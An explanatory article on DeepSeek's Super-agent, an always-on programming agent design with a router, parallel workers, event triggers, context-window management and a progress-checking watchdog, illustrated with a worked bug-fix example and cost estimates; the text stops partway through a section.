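# DeepSeek's Super-agent: an autonomous programming agent

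## What DeepSeek released

Super-agent is a design for an AI agent that is always online and does programming work for a team of software developers. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, made it public on 31 October 2026. The company's Harness team, which builds its software for agents, posted a long technical article in Chinese on the messaging app WeChat, under a title that translates as "Super-agent design exploration: towards more autonomous agent systems". The team also published a partial implementation, dsh-superagent-prototype, on the code-hosting site GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code.

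DeepSeek calls the code a research prototype and "not an official DeepSeek product", as Constantin (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats*. In the first line of its article, reproduced in full in *DeepSeek发布全新Agent架构* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, the team says that the piece discusses architecture for engineers and does not introduce existing features of DeepSeek Harness, the company's published software for running agents. In the two days after the release, much of the press nevertheless treated it as the launch of a rival to Claude Code, the programming agent of the American company Anthropic. Kitson (2026), in *DeepSeek launches AI agent that can carry out programming tasks independently*, wrote that DeepSeek had "launched an open-source program for autonomous programming", which suggests a finished product that the company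 stands behind. Some reporters described the release correctly, including 李 (2026), who told Chinese readers in *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构* that it was closer to a new way of thinking than to a new product.

The name "Super-agent" can mean the design in the article, the public prototype, or the version that the Harness team runs for its own development work. These overlap, but the public code differs from the internal version and does not yet include some of the article's ideas, according to the project's introduction on GitHub, which Constantin cites. The prototype grew out of the team's daily work and serves a single GitHub repository (one project's store of code), according to TechNode's *DeepSeek team open-sources proactive coding agent research prototype* (2026). The team says the internal version runs continuously and helps to reproduce and fix faults, answer comments on proposed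 code, and develop DeepSeek Harness itself. Anyone can download and examine the prototype, but outsiders depend on DeepSeek for information about the internal version.

### An agent fixing a bug

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program on its own, so a model used for programming work needs other software to carry out those actions.

The web page for DeepSeek Harness shows a very small repair to a function that receives a name and returns it unchanged, to serve as a label. Someone who saved a document under a name made only of spaces would see a blank label. The repair replaces one line with two. The first strips the spaces from both ends of the name. The second returns whatever remains, or the word "Untitled" if nothing remains.

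An agent could reach that repair as follows. A developer types in the complaint. The surrounding software sends it to the model with a list of tools, such as a command that searches files. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and then a request, in a fixed format, to search the project for the function. The software runs the search, appends the result to the text, and sends everything back to the model. The model's next three requests may be to read the file, change it, and run the project's tests. If a test fails, the software appends the error message too, and the model will usually request another change. When the model produces an answer without a tool request, the software stops and shows the answer to the developer.

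On a shared project, the work normally ends in a pull request, a proposed change to the code that other developers can read, comment on and, if they are satisfied, merge into the main version. Pogorelec (2026) noted in *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work* that people do the merging by default in the Super-agent prototype.

The harness is the software around the model, and an agent is the two together, working towards a goal over many steps. 叶 (2026) reported in June, in *加码Harness人才布局，DeepSeek的AI发展路径由轻转重？*, that the Harness team expresses this as "Model+Harness=Agent". According to the same article, the harness determines which tools the model can call, which files and services it can reach, how information passes between several agents, and when a run ends. A better harness can therefore make an agent more useful without any change to the model.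 Super-agent is an attempt at this kind of improvement. Its novelty is in the harness, and the release did not include a new model.

A session is one continuous run of a model, with its own history. The history in the example starts with the complaint and grows with every search result, file and error message. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to supply the history again at each step. This gets expensive because providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a word or part of one. If the first call contains 10,000 tokens and each of nine further steps adds 2,000, the history ends up 28,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 190,000 tokens over the ten calls.

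Providers reduce the cost by caching. They store the results of processing text they have already received, and charge much less when the same text arrives again. noze's *DeepSeek Harness*, a technical review of the software, lists the prices for DeepSeek's cheaper "flash" model on 16 August 2026 as $0.14 per million tokens of new input, $0.0028 per million of cached input and $0.28 per million of output. At those rates, the input in the example costs a little over 0.4 cents, against about 2.7 cents without a cache. New input costs fifty times as much as cached input, so a token count is of little use for estimating the bill unless it separates the two. DeepSeek may have changed its prices since then.

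A model also has a limit on how much text it can take into account at once, called its context window, and a long task can fill it. The Harness team writes that results suffer when the details of several jobs pile up in one session.

### Why one session does one thing at a time

Engineers call the cycle in the example a ReAct loop, a name made from "reasoning" and "acting". The model reasons, requests an action, receives the result, and repeats.

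Each turn of the loop depends on the one before it, because the model needs the test result in its history before it can produce a sensible next change. The history is a single sequence of text that grows at one end. If the tests take ten minutes and a colleague asks for a review of unrelated code in the third minute, the harness can either make the colleague wait until the tests finish or add the request to the same history, which leaves two unrelated jobs sharing one context window.

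Some harnesses can reduce this problem by running a slow command in the background or letting the main session start a helper session, called a "subagent", for part of the work. DeepSeek Harness comes with a subagent plugin. But the main session still has to process each result in turn, and it remains the only place where anyone can talk to the agent.

Developers mostly open several sessions and move between them, so they have to remember which session has what information. The Harness team writes that one person can usually follow only three to five active sessions. This is the team's own observation, not a study result, so it is best read as the experience of one group of programmers who use agents heavily. The team's argument doesn't depend on the exact number, though. If a person has to steer each session, human attention limits how many tasks can run at once. A better model makes harder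 tasks possible but may do little to raise that limit.

The team believes that connecting an ordinary agent to a chat application does not remove the problem. The session still blocks while it works, the tasks still mix, and an agent running on a laptop stops when the laptop goes offline. The team proposes putting a permanent router between people and the sessions, and giving each task to a separate worker.

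### How DeepSeek got here

DeepSeek became known for its models. In January 2025, it showed that it could build a world-class model with far fewer resources than its American rivals, setting off what Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) calls a market meltdown. Its interest in agents became visible that December, when it updated its V3.2 model and, as 叶 recounts, stressed the model's abilities as an agent.

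DeepSeek formed its Harness team in 2026. *DeepSeek’s Harness team rushes to join the global AI agent race* (Chang, 2026) reports that Cui Tianyi, a former quantitative trader at Jane Street, joined in March to lead it. In May, Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, disclosed that the team was building "CodeHarness from the ground up" and hinted at a separate product named "DeepSeek Code". In June, Cui complained publicly of an acute staff shortage and reported interviewing candidates every day. The team wanted researchers, product managers and engineers, and expected the engineers to be heavy users of agents. By mid-August it had its own verified WeChat account, which The Star's *DeepSeek publicises efforts to challenge Anthropic’s Claude Code* (2026) interpreted as a sign of the company's intentions. The team released Super-agent through its official account eleven weeks later.

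DeepSeek released the Super-agent's foundation, DeepSeek Harness, before the agent itself. It opened the Harness source code on 13 August 2026, according to the software catalogue entry *DeepSeek Harness*. This was a developer preview, meant for programmers who can put up with faults. It had a web interface and the MIT licence, and DeepSeek warned that coming changes might break whatever people built on it, according to TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026).

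DeepSeek Harness is built on a framework named Cordis. Its kernel only attaches and detaches plugins and tracks the dependencies between them. The plugins provide all of the agent's functions. DeepSeek lists models, tools, sessions, storage, loops, scheduling and the user interface among the parts that developers can swap or recombine. In a demonstration on the company's page, a user asks for a countdown timer. The agent writes a plugin of more than 600 lines, installs it in the running program, corrects it and checks that it works in 5 minutes and 24 seconds. The demonstration shows how the parts fit together, but DeepSeek chose the example, so it doesn't show how often such requests succeed.

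In DeepSeek Harness, developers can replace the sessions, the scheduling and the loop that decides when the model runs. This let the Harness team publish its Super-agent prototype as a bundle that users add to the existing software. In many other programs the loop sits deep in the code, and a developer who wanted an agent made of many sessions would have to rewrite the program. However, the prototype depends on software that its makers still expect to change.

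DeepSeek Harness had entered public preview by the time the Super-agent article appeared. It now has a desktop application for Windows and recent Apple computers, and DeepSeek presents it as a tool for documents, spreadsheets and scheduled tasks as well as code. The company's page shows it running a model labelled DeepSeek-V41-Flash, apparently a successor to V4 Flash, the cheap programming model released on 31 July. The noze review found that users can also connect the harness to another provider's model if that provider offers a compatible interface, but found no built-in support for running a model on the user's own machine.

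DeepSeek counted 1.54 million daily users of DeepSeek Harness on 4 November and about 35,000 plugins by outside developers, according to Amplifying's *deepseek harness*, an entry in an index of agents. The company also reported roughly 92 trillion tokens a day. If all of those came from Harness users, they average about 60 million tokens each per day, probably in good part because session histories are sent repeatedly. These figures don't measure the use of Super-agent, because they cover all of DeepSeek Harness, including work unrelated to programming, and the prototype is one optional addition to it.

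DeepSeek's first funding round, in June, raised 51 billion yuan from investors that included the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. On 22 October Bloomberg reported a second round of 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, with the same two companies among the largest investors. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports DeepSeek Round at 100 Billion Yuan, About Twice June Raise* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* (2026), the round had not been formally completed that day and valued DeepSeek at about $75 billion before the new money. Eleven days later, Kitson wrote that DeepSeek had raised the sum to realise its ambitions for autonomous programming. The October reports had linked the money more generally to DeepSeek's competition with the leading American laboratories.

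DeepSeek does not appear to have turned the prototype into a product since. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that it had announced one or released a major new version, although small code changes on GitHub seldom make the news. In November, DeepSeek did announce a plan for an official marketplace for Harness plugins.

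## How the system is built

In a text reprinted by 东方财富网, the Harness team bases its case for Super-agent on a change in programmers' work. Over the past year, the team writes, agents have come to finish hard single tasks with less and less step-by-step supervision, and people have shifted to making decisions and checking results. Models have also become better at working with other models, so running many sessions together is now practical. But a person can still follow only three to five of them, so the team says human attention limits how many tasks can run at once.

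数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *折腾了整整1年，毫无保留地分享一下我这套Agent自动化系统*, called this the most important sentence in the article. The Chinese blogger, who has spent almost a year building a private agent system, compares the problem to one faced by Zhu Yuanzhang, the first Ming emperor. In 1380 Zhu abolished the office of chancellor and had the six ministries report directly to him. Four years later an official counted eight days of paperwork and found 1,660 memorials raising more than 3,000 matters, around 400 a day for Zhu to settle alone. The blogger writes that with ordinary agents, the user has to start every job, and nothing happens while the window is closed. This is one more heavy user's experience, so it makes it more believable that a limit exists but doesn't help determine the number.

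A person supervising several sessions has to remember what each one was doing and judge what it has produced. A router that hides the sessions mostly removes the need to remember. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a session works unattended for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a person's time, 1 to recall where things stood and 3 to judge the result. The cycle lasts 16 minutes, so one person can keep 16 ÷ 4 = 4 sessions busy. Without the minute of recall, the figure rises to 15 ÷ 3 = 5, which is only a modest gain. Reaching ten sessions would require either 27 minutes of work between interruptions or judging each result in 80 seconds. On these numbers, a large gain depends on workers that can go longer without help and on an agent that brings people fewer things to judge.

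### Four properties

The team wants an agent with four properties, which Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* (2026) translates as continuity, efficiency, proactivity and persistence.

Continuity means that people deal with what feels like a single agent, in the places where they already work, without having to remember which session contains which information. If a developer chooses plan A in the group chat and later switches to plan B in a pull request comment, the agent should follow the change. Efficiency means that the agent replies quickly and works on several complex tasks at once without loss of quality. A person should be able to give the next instruction before the agent finishes the last one. A proactive agent watches events around it, acts without instruction on those worth handling, and otherwise stays quiet. A persistent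 agent stays online, works directly in the user's real environment, and recovers by itself when something goes wrong during a long run.

The team argues that a single ReAct loop cannot provide all of this, and proposes five modules instead. A router layer and a worker layer, together with asynchronous conversation handling, provide continuity and efficiency. The agent is proactive because events such as chat messages and failed tests can start work without an explicit prompt. For persistence, the design separates the running loop, the stored records and the machine that holds the code, and adds an outside watchdog.

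According to *DeepSeek发布最新Agent架构 让AI指挥AI* (钱, 张 and colleagues, 2026), the team acknowledges that it offers no new theory and is applying classic ideas from computer systems, such as task scheduling and event-driven processing, to agents. The team expects other builders of always-on agents to arrive at similar designs because they face the same constraints. One weakness is that a language model does much of the scheduling in Super-agent and can misread a message or send it to the wrong place, whereas an operating system's scheduler follows fixed rules and cannot misunderstand a request.

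### One session for everything, or one for every event

Suppose a developer reports in the team chat that documents whose names contain only spaces show a blank label, as in the earlier example. Ten minutes later, a colleague comments on GitHub that long names overflow the label and should be limited to 80 characters. Both changes belong in the same small function.

If a single session handles everything, its history already contains the first repair when the second request arrives, so the model can extend what it wrote. But the colleague and everyone else who writes that afternoon have to wait for the first job to finish, and unrelated jobs get mixed in one history.

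If every event starts a new session, both jobs begin at once and the system completes the most work per hour. But neither session's history contains the other's work, so the two sessions may rewrite the function in incompatible ways. Each also sends its own reply, so the developers get two answers from what should be one agent.

The team describes this as a basic trade-off between continuity and throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time. It addresses this by making the router responsible for continuity and the workers for throughput.

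With that division in place, the team thinks users no longer need to see sessions at all. It regards managing them by hand as a leftover from the programming interfaces of language models. In today's products, a session is both the text that the model takes into account and the folder in which people organise a project. If a designer separates the two, people could see a list of tasks or one long chat, for example, regardless of how the underlying sessions are arranged. The team treats that choice as a product question, separate from the architecture.

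### What the router and the workers do

The router handles conversation with people on every channel. It also collects all information and decisions that concern more than one task, so it serves as the system's shared memory and puts events in order. If plan A arrives by chat at 10:00 and plan B arrives on GitHub at 10:05, the router keeps both in sequence in one history, and the later instruction can override the earlier one. The team borrows the term "sequence point" for this role.

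The router carries out none of the tasks itself. The team says it may not need a shell, the tool through which an agent runs commands on a computer. Without one, it cannot be held up by a ten-minute test run or fill its history with test logs. The router only has to recognise what a message is about and pass the work on, so the team found that a lighter model was often fast and good enough. Some of the routing may need no model at all. These are one team's impressions, however. If a light model sends a comment to the wrong worker, a much stronger model's work can be wasted, so the saving from using a light model depends on how clear the incoming messages are.

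A permanent session's history keeps growing, and the router's context window cannot hold the full record of every past task. The system therefore keeps summaries and references in the window and looks up the rest when a person brings up an old task. According to 李, this eases the problem of lost information.

The router can be cheap to run if its history stays in the provider's cache. A router with a history of 100,000 tokens might make 1,000 calls a day. At the August prices for DeepSeek's flash model, rereading that history would cost about 28 cents a day if every call found it in the cache, and $14 if none did. Keeping the cost low therefore depends on adding only to the end of the history, because an edit near the start would force the provider to process everything after it again.

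A worker is a separate session with a full set of tools and one task. Its history contains only that task. The team says workers usually need the strongest model because the quality of the code depends directly on them. A worker can start subagents of its own, or even be a whole team of agents. In either case, the router still assigns one task and receives reports on it. The team thinks this arrangement would also suit a personal assistant. The user would jump between topics in a single chat, while a different worker handled each topic in the background.

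Workers report to the router, and only the router writes to people. In the label example, the router could tell the developers about both changes in a single message. But it starts with only the workers' reports, which leave out much of what the workers did. If a developer asks why the repair strips spaces from both ends of a name, the router may have to retrieve the reason from the worker's history. According to 字母榜's *详解Super Agent* (2026), an explainer for general readers, DeepSeek acknowledges that many sessions also use more tokens than one. One likely reason is that each worker has to read the relevant code itself.

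Workers do not usually communicate with one another either. The team expects conflicts between them to appear in shared places, especially pull requests. Every worker subscribed to the discussion there receives the same notifications and can try to resolve the conflict. The router relays information in the few remaining cases.

This seems less reliable when two workers change the same function in separate pull requests. Unless a worker subscribes to both discussions, it gets no notice of the other change. The router might connect the two, but it has not read the code. Git, the version-control software underneath GitHub, reports a conflict when someone tries to merge the second change, but only if the edits overlap. It gives no warning when changes in different files are incompatible.

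### How a router differs from a team leader

A central session that hands out work looks much like an agent team, a common arrangement in which a lead agent splits one complex job into steps and gives them to helpers. According to the Harness team, the central session needs to understand less than a lead agent does. The steps of one job depend closely on each other, so a lead agent must know the job in detail, plan the parts and coordinate constantly, which takes a great deal of reasoning. The central session, as a router, deals only with the relations between whole tasks. 网易科技's *人类注意力不够用了？* (2026) adds that an agent team breaks up when its job is done, while Super-agent goes on to whatever comes next.

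字母榜 treats a router and a group of subagents as completely different things, partly to answer an objection. Days earlier, Anthropic had published an article whose main point, in 字母榜's summary, was that a large group of subagents is less efficient than a single agent. If a router is different, the objection does not apply to it.

DeepSeek's own claim is smaller. The Harness team accepts that an agent team already has the two-layer design if a prompt forbids its main session to do any of the work and tells it only to talk to people and hand separate tasks to the members. The distinction is then a rule about what the central session does, and the objection still partly holds. If the tasks are independent, a router has little to coordinate and Anthropic's point hardly matters. If two tasks turn out to depend on each other, as in the label example, one of the sessions has to coordinate them in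 detail, and the design deliberately keeps that detail away from the router. The workers would have to manage it between themselves, or the router would have to notice the connection early and give both requests to one worker.

### Why one router can keep up

The team chose the simplest version, in which one permanent session handles every new request. They found that it did not become a bottleneck as easily as one would expect.

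The harness holds new events while the model works on a call, then puts all of them into the next call. When few events arrive, each one gets its own call and a quick response, and the batches grow automatically as events arrive faster.

Batching saves time because a language model processes its input in parallel, in a stage called prefill, but produces its output one token at a time. The router's calls have a long input, much of it history, and a short output, such as an instruction to start a worker. Adding a few more messages to the end of the input therefore adds little to the total time.

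The team makes this argument in words, and a simple formula captures it. Let F be the fixed time that a call takes, c the extra time for each event in it, and n the number of events. Then:

time per decision = (F + c × n) ÷ n = F ÷ n + c

Here is what happens with invented values of 5 seconds for F and a quarter of a second for c:

| Events in the call | Length of the call | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
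| 1 | 5.25 seconds | 5.25 seconds |
| 4 | 6 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 10 | 7.5 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| 20 | 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

As the batch grows, each event's share of the fixed time shrinks and the time per decision approaches c. DeepSeek measured this kind of drop in its experiments.

The same formula shows when the router would fall behind. If r events arrive per second, the next batch contains the r × (F + c × n) events that arrive during the current call. At a steady rate, the batch size settles where as many events arrive during a call as the call clears, which is n = r × F ÷ (1 − r × c). With the invented values and one event per second, each call handles between six and seven events and takes a little under seven seconds. At two events per second, the batch is 20 and the call takes ten seconds. At four per second, or 1 ÷ c, the queue grows without end. A router that took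 events singly could handle only one every 5.25 seconds, so batching multiplies its capacity by 21.

This adds some delay for users. An event that arrives halfway through a ten-second call waits five seconds for that call to end, then ten more for its own call. The delay hardly matters for a request that will keep a worker busy for fifteen minutes.

The router would run into trouble sooner than the formula implies, because the formula omits two limits that the team names, the length of the context window and the number of events a model can handle accurately at once. A batch of 20 messages may take only ten seconds, but the model could still overlook a bug report in it. The value of c also varies, because output is the slow part of a call, and a real request needs an instruction to a worker while a joke in the group chat needs no output.

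The team says one router is enough for its current size, with some help from a mechanism that sends follow-up messages straight to the right worker. Other developers can learn from this that the simple version can work for a real group of programmers, but not how large a group it could serve.

For larger groups, the team suggests several layers of filtering inside the router or sharding, which means dividing the events among several router sessions. Two sessions could handle about twice the load, but each would hold only part of the memory. If one handled the chat and the other handled GitHub, a developer who chose plan A in the chat and plan B on GitHub would be dealing with two sessions, and the agent would lose the continuity that the router is meant to provide. Splitting by project would do less damage, but the problem would remain for matters that concern two projects. The more finely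 a developer divides the router, the closer the system comes to starting a fresh session for every event, with the problems that brings. The team accepts that this trade-off will remain until someone solves the problem of global memory.

### Answering while the work goes on

The two layers keep the router free, but a slow command can still block a worker. If a developer changes the plan three minutes into a ten-minute test run, the worker spends seven more minutes testing code the developer no longer wants.

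The design replaces this with an asynchronous loop, in which slow commands run in the background. 字母榜 compares it to a waiter who takes an order to the kitchen and then returns to the other guests. The agent confirms that the work has started and delivers the result later. In the meantime, people can add a requirement, stop the job or ask for something else. DeepSeek Harness already includes the mechanism but leaves it off by default, as 钱 and colleagues note, so the loop still blocks unless the user changes the settings.

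An asynchronous loop makes a session responsive but doesn't keep tasks apart, so the design still needs a separate worker for each one. Running work in the background also means that a result can arrive after the situation has changed, which doesn't happen in the ordinary loop. By the time the tests for plan A finish, the worker may already have rewritten the code for plan B, and the model has to recognise that the failures belong to plan A.

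An agent connected to a group chat, GitHub and email has to choose where to send each reply and whether to reply at all, whereas in a chat window everything the model writes goes to the person who asked. This is another reason to have the router write all the replies. It has the messages from every channel in one history, so it can reply where the latest instruction came from and avoid telling the same people the same thing twice.

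### Surviving a closed laptop

Super-agent's loop, which calls the model, runs in the cloud, and a database holds the state of each session. The code, files and programming tools can stay on the developer's own machine, where a small background program, called a daemon, receives commands from the cloud and sends back the results. By contrast, a programming agent that keeps its loop, history and code on a developer's laptop stops when the laptop closes.

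The separation works because the harness has to supply the history at every call anyway, and the model works the same way whichever machine the history comes from. If a cloud machine fails, another can load the session from the database and continue from the last recorded step. DeepSeek Harness suits this design because its replaceable plugins cover storage and, according to DeepSeek, sandboxes, which are the closed-off environments where an agent runs commands.

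A task that needs files on a closed laptop has to wait, although the router can still answer questions and workers on other machines can carry on. Some press accounts overstate the benefit. 钱 and colleagues write that tasks can continue while the computer is offline, whereas *DeepSeek 重磅发布全新 Agent 架构* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, says more carefully that the tasks concerned can go on once the device is back online. To be fully independent of the laptop, a team would have to keep a working copy of the code on a machine that never sleeps. The design allows this because the files don't have to stay on the user's machine.

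Recovery is also difficult when the connection drops after the daemon has run a command but before the database has recorded the result, a familiar problem in distributed systems. When the loop restarts, the history contains a request without an answer, and there is no way to tell from it whether the command ran. Running tests twice is harmless, but posting a comment twice is annoying, and deleting or publishing something twice can be much worse. A careful implementation would therefore check whether the command had already taken effect before repeating it.

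### The watchdog

A traditional watchdog is a timer that restarts a machine when its software stops sending a regular signal. This catches crashes, but an agent can fail while its process is still running. If a server needed for the tests is down, for example, the agent can spend hours changing the code and rerunning the failing tests, with each round adding to the history and the bill. An ordinary monitor would report that the program is healthy and busy.

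Super-agent's watchdog therefore checks the work as well as the process. It looks at whether a task is making progress or is stuck in a useless loop, and tries to repair any problem it finds, according to 新浪网's *刚刚，DeepSeek重磅发布全新Agent架构* (2026), a reprint of an APPSO report. 字母榜 adds that it also checks whether the work has gone in the wrong direction. The watchdog runs outside the agent, so it can survive if the agent crashes. An outside check can also start with a clean history, without the mistaken assumptions that led the agent into the loop.

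Judging progress is harder than noticing a crash. A test run that takes forty minutes looks the same from outside as a stalled task. If the watchdog steps in early, it will interrupt good work, but if it waits, it will let useless loops run up costs. Checking direction is harder still, because the watchdog needs a statement of the goal to compare the work with. The obvious choice is the task as the router assigned it. That would let the watchdog catch a worker that had wandered off into some other part of the code, but not a task that the router had misunderstood. The worker would make steady progress on the wrong thing, and the mistake would probably go unnoticed until a person read the pull request.

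## How an event becomes a finished task

Super-agent takes most of its input from events, not typed prompts. The Harness team calls these events triggers, and they include chat messages, emails, calendar reminders, comments on code and automated test results. The public prototype covers a smaller range, receiving requests through GitHub and, optionally, the workplace chat app Feishu, according to TechNode.

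The team's article, as reprinted on 东方财富网, shows a case from the internal instance. People described a fault in a group chat without addressing the agent, which found the cause and submitted a pull request. The example below follows the same steps with the blank-label bug from earlier. The mechanisms are DeepSeek's, but the names, times and numbers are illustrative unless a source is cited beside them.

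At 14:02, a developer named Mei posts in the team's problem-report chat that the sidebar has an empty entry again. Mei doesn't tag the agent or ask anyone to do anything.

### Filtering out the chatter

Most messages in a group chat have nothing to do with the agent. 李 reports the team's view that having a large model judge every message from scratch would make the delay and computing cost hard to bear. The team therefore borrows the division between a fast path and a slow path from computer systems. Ordinary code makes the decisions that are already clear and stable, and a flexible but slow language model handles the rest.

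The code checks where an event comes from, which group it belongs to and whether the sender, a person or a bot, is on a list of permitted ones. For each source, the team can choose among three settings: ignore it, respond only to explicit requests, or treat its events as candidates for the model to look at. A team might set things up like this:

| Source | Setting |
|---|---|
| Chat for problem reports | Treat as candidates |
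| Comments on the project's pull requests | Treat as candidates |
| General office chat | Respond only to explicit requests |
| Bot that announces new releases | Ignore |

Mei's message comes from the first source, so it goes to the model. The same message in the general office chat would not have reached the model, because it contains no request for the agent.

The model then compares the message with policies the team has written in plain language. One policy might be to start a background investigation whenever someone describes a malfunction that a person could try to reproduce. A fixed rule could not reliably identify such messages, because "the sidebar forgot my document again" may be a bug report or a joke. Because the policies are part of a prompt, the team can add or switch off a policy by editing a sentence.

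Saving money is a weaker reason for the first stage than the team suggests. Even if the router in the earlier cost example processed 2,000 chat messages a day in separate calls, rereading its cached history would cost only about 56 cents. A stronger model would cost more, but the length of the history is a bigger problem. If each message and its surrounding text add 200 tokens, a day of chatter adds 400,000 tokens to the router's history, with the few decisions worth remembering scattered among them.

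The fixed rules also help with accuracy, because the model cannot misjudge irrelevant messages that the code has already removed. DeepSeek's experiments simulated a workplace with about 300 messages and 20 requests for work, according to 钱 and colleagues. If a model recognised 95% of the requests in such a stream and wrongly picked out 5% of the other messages, it would flag 19 real requests and 14 false ones. More than four in ten of the jobs it started would then be pointless.

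The rules can fail too. If Mei reports the bug in a chat that nobody put on the list, no model reads the message and the agent doesn't respond. It also doesn't respond when a message needs no action, so the team has no obvious way to tell the two situations apart.

### From the first message to a worker

Mei's message fits a policy, so the router creates a worker, gives it the task and subscribes it to the thread. A thread is a series of related events, such as the messages under one chat topic, the comments on one pull request, or the emails in one exchange.

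At 14:06 Mei adds, under the same topic, that the entry belongs to a document whose name is only spaces. The harness looks up the thread, finds a subscribed worker and delivers the message straight to it, without a decision from the router. The router handles the first event of a new task and matters that concern several tasks, while program code delivers the rest. 字母榜 compares this to a repair job in which the customer, once a technician has accepted the job, talks to the technician instead of the service desk. When DeepSeek removed direct delivery in its experiments, the router had to make about 30% more decisions.

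Direct delivery also makes mistakes less likely, because a lookup always finds the right worker for a known thread, while a model that forwards each message may sometimes pick the wrong worker. But the lookup only works if people keep to their threads. If Mei had posted the second message as a new topic, as people in a hurry often do, the harness would have treated it as a new event, and the router would have had to connect it to the first message.

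The router can still observe every event, including those that go directly to workers. But instructions for a task in progress now reach the worker from several threads without passing through the router first, so the worker itself has to recognize when a later instruction on GitHub replaces an earlier one from the chat.

### Two workers on one pull request

A worker can subscribe to several threads, and a thread can have several workers. In the earlier example, the first worker opens pull request 212 with its repair a little later in the afternoon and subscribes to the discussion there. A colleague, Jun, then comments with the second request, an 80-character limit on long names.

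The harness delivers Jun's comment to the first worker, which has the task of fixing blank labels. The comment falls outside that task, so the worker hands it back to the router for reassignment. If a whole thread had ceased to concern the worker, it could also cancel its subscription. The router starts a second worker for the length limit and, because the request came from pull request 212, subscribes it to that thread too. The subscriptions then look like this:

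| Thread | Subscribed workers |
|---|---|
| Chat topic about the empty entry | First worker |
| Pull request 212 | First worker, second worker |

Both workers now receive every new event on pull request 212. When the first uploads a revised repair, the second can read the new version of the function and fit the length limit around it without the two sessions exchanging messages.

If Jun had asked in a separate chat topic, the router might have started the second worker without a subscription to pull request 212. Neither worker would then have been notified of the other's changes, as with the separate pull requests discussed earlier.

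Even a shared subscription does not guarantee that the workers resolve a conflict. Both may respond to the same comment by changing the same lines, or each may leave the change to the other. Human developers also have this problem, and usually solve it by saying who will do what. The router could assign the change to one worker, but only if a worker reports the clash.

Shared subscriptions also take up space in the workers' histories. If five workers subscribe to a pull request that receives 60 comments, the harness makes 300 deliveries, though most of the comments probably matter to only one worker.

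A worker also has to judge whether to hand an event back, and it can get this wrong. The first worker might have added the length limit to its own repair. That would do little harm here, and a human developer might well have made both changes together. But on a larger task, a worker that accepts every extra request ends up with several jobs in one context window, which the two layers exist to prevent.

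### What to put in the context window

The worker that receives Mei's message starts with an empty history, and someone has to decide what the harness adds to it besides the message. If the harness adds too little, the model has to take extra steps to read what it needs with tools. Adding too much fills the context window and distracts the model from the task, and the team writes that wasting the window wastes the model's intelligence.

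Super-agent treats the context window like a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds what a program will probably use next. It manages the window with two operations, "Inline" and "Spill", named after techniques used by compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. A compiler inlines a short function by copying its contents to the place that calls it, which avoids a jump to the function. It spills a value by moving it to ordinary memory when the processor runs out of registers, its fastest storage.

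In Super-agent, Inline means putting information the model will probably need soon directly into the window. Spill means leaving long or seldom-used material outside the window and keeping a summary or reference in it, so that the model can fetch the full material.

The team recommends starting with the minimum and adding to it. For Mei's message, the minimum would be an identifier and a short summary of the content. The next step adds the identifiers of closely related things, such as the thread and any message Mei was replying to. The step after that adds nearby content, such as the first 50 characters of a linked item or the messages just before and after Mei's. For a comment on code, the neighbouring comments in the same review replace those messages. This choice relies on locality, which means that programs tend to use data close to what they have just used, and conversations follow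 the same pattern. If the message before Mei's was "did anyone change the sidebar this morning?", the worker has a useful hint without looking for it.

Now suppose Mei also pastes an error log of 40,000 tokens. The harness cuts the log off at a low length limit and leaves a way to continue reading. This is simple, but the position of the cut matters because many logs end with the error itself. A worker that sees only the beginning may read through an hour of normal operation and miss the one useful line.

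How likely must it be that the model will need something before it is worth including? Let I be the cost of including an item from the start and F the extra cost of fetching it later. Including it always costs I. Leaving it out costs nothing if the model never needs it, and I + F if it does, because the fetched text ends up in the history as well. Including it is therefore cheaper when:

probability of need > I ÷ (I + F)

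The earlier flash prices show roughly how large this threshold is. Suppose the worker has a cached history of 40,000 tokens and 50 steps left, and that a fetch request takes 100 output tokens. F is then about 0.014 cents. Including a neighbouring message of 200 tokens costs 0.0056 cents, counting the later rereadings, so it is worth including if the chance that the model will need it is above about 29%. Including the 40,000-token log costs 1.12 cents, which raises the threshold to nearly 99%.

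These amounts are tiny, and the formula leaves out two things that probably matter more. An extra step slows the worker, which favours including an item, and surplus text can distract the model, which favours leaving it out. Still, the calculation supports the team's general approach, which is to include short neighbouring items when the model has a fair chance of using them, and long ones only when it is almost certain to need them.

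### Following the links to an old task

Identifiers become more useful as the system ages. Every trigger, thread and worker session has its own identifier. When the model retrieves one of these objects, the result includes short summaries and identifiers of the most closely linked objects, so the model can follow a network of references one link at a time. The team calls this chained recall.

Three weeks after the repair, Mei returns to the old chat topic and asks why the label function strips spaces from both ends of a name. The router's window no longer contains the details of the task, but the new message includes the identifier of its thread. The router retrieves the thread and finds the identifier of the worker that handled the bug. It then retrieves that worker's record, which contains the reasoning behind the repair and the identifier of pull request 212, where the reviewers' comments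 are. The router needs at most three retrievals to answer Mei's question.

The team's own example follows much the same path, from a current message to its thread, then to a related worker session, and then to another code review that the worker was involved in.

Following each link takes a model call, and the model has only a short summary to help it choose the next one. If every object refers to five others, as many as 125 objects lie three links away. If the model follows the wrong link, it can go back and try another, but this takes time and leaves irrelevant text in the history.

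Chained recall also needs a starting point, so it works best for old tasks that a new event already points to. Mei asked the question in the old topic, so the first identifier led to the task. If Mei had asked it in a new topic, or in person to someone who then typed it into another chat, the surrounding identifiers would not have led to the task. The router would then have had to recognise the task from the summaries in its window or search the stored records by keyword.

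### Fixing the bug before anyone asks

Back at 14:06, the worker has found that a document whose name contains only spaces produces an empty entry. Mei and Jun are still discussing in the chat whether the fault lies in the sidebar or the files, and nobody has decided to fix it.

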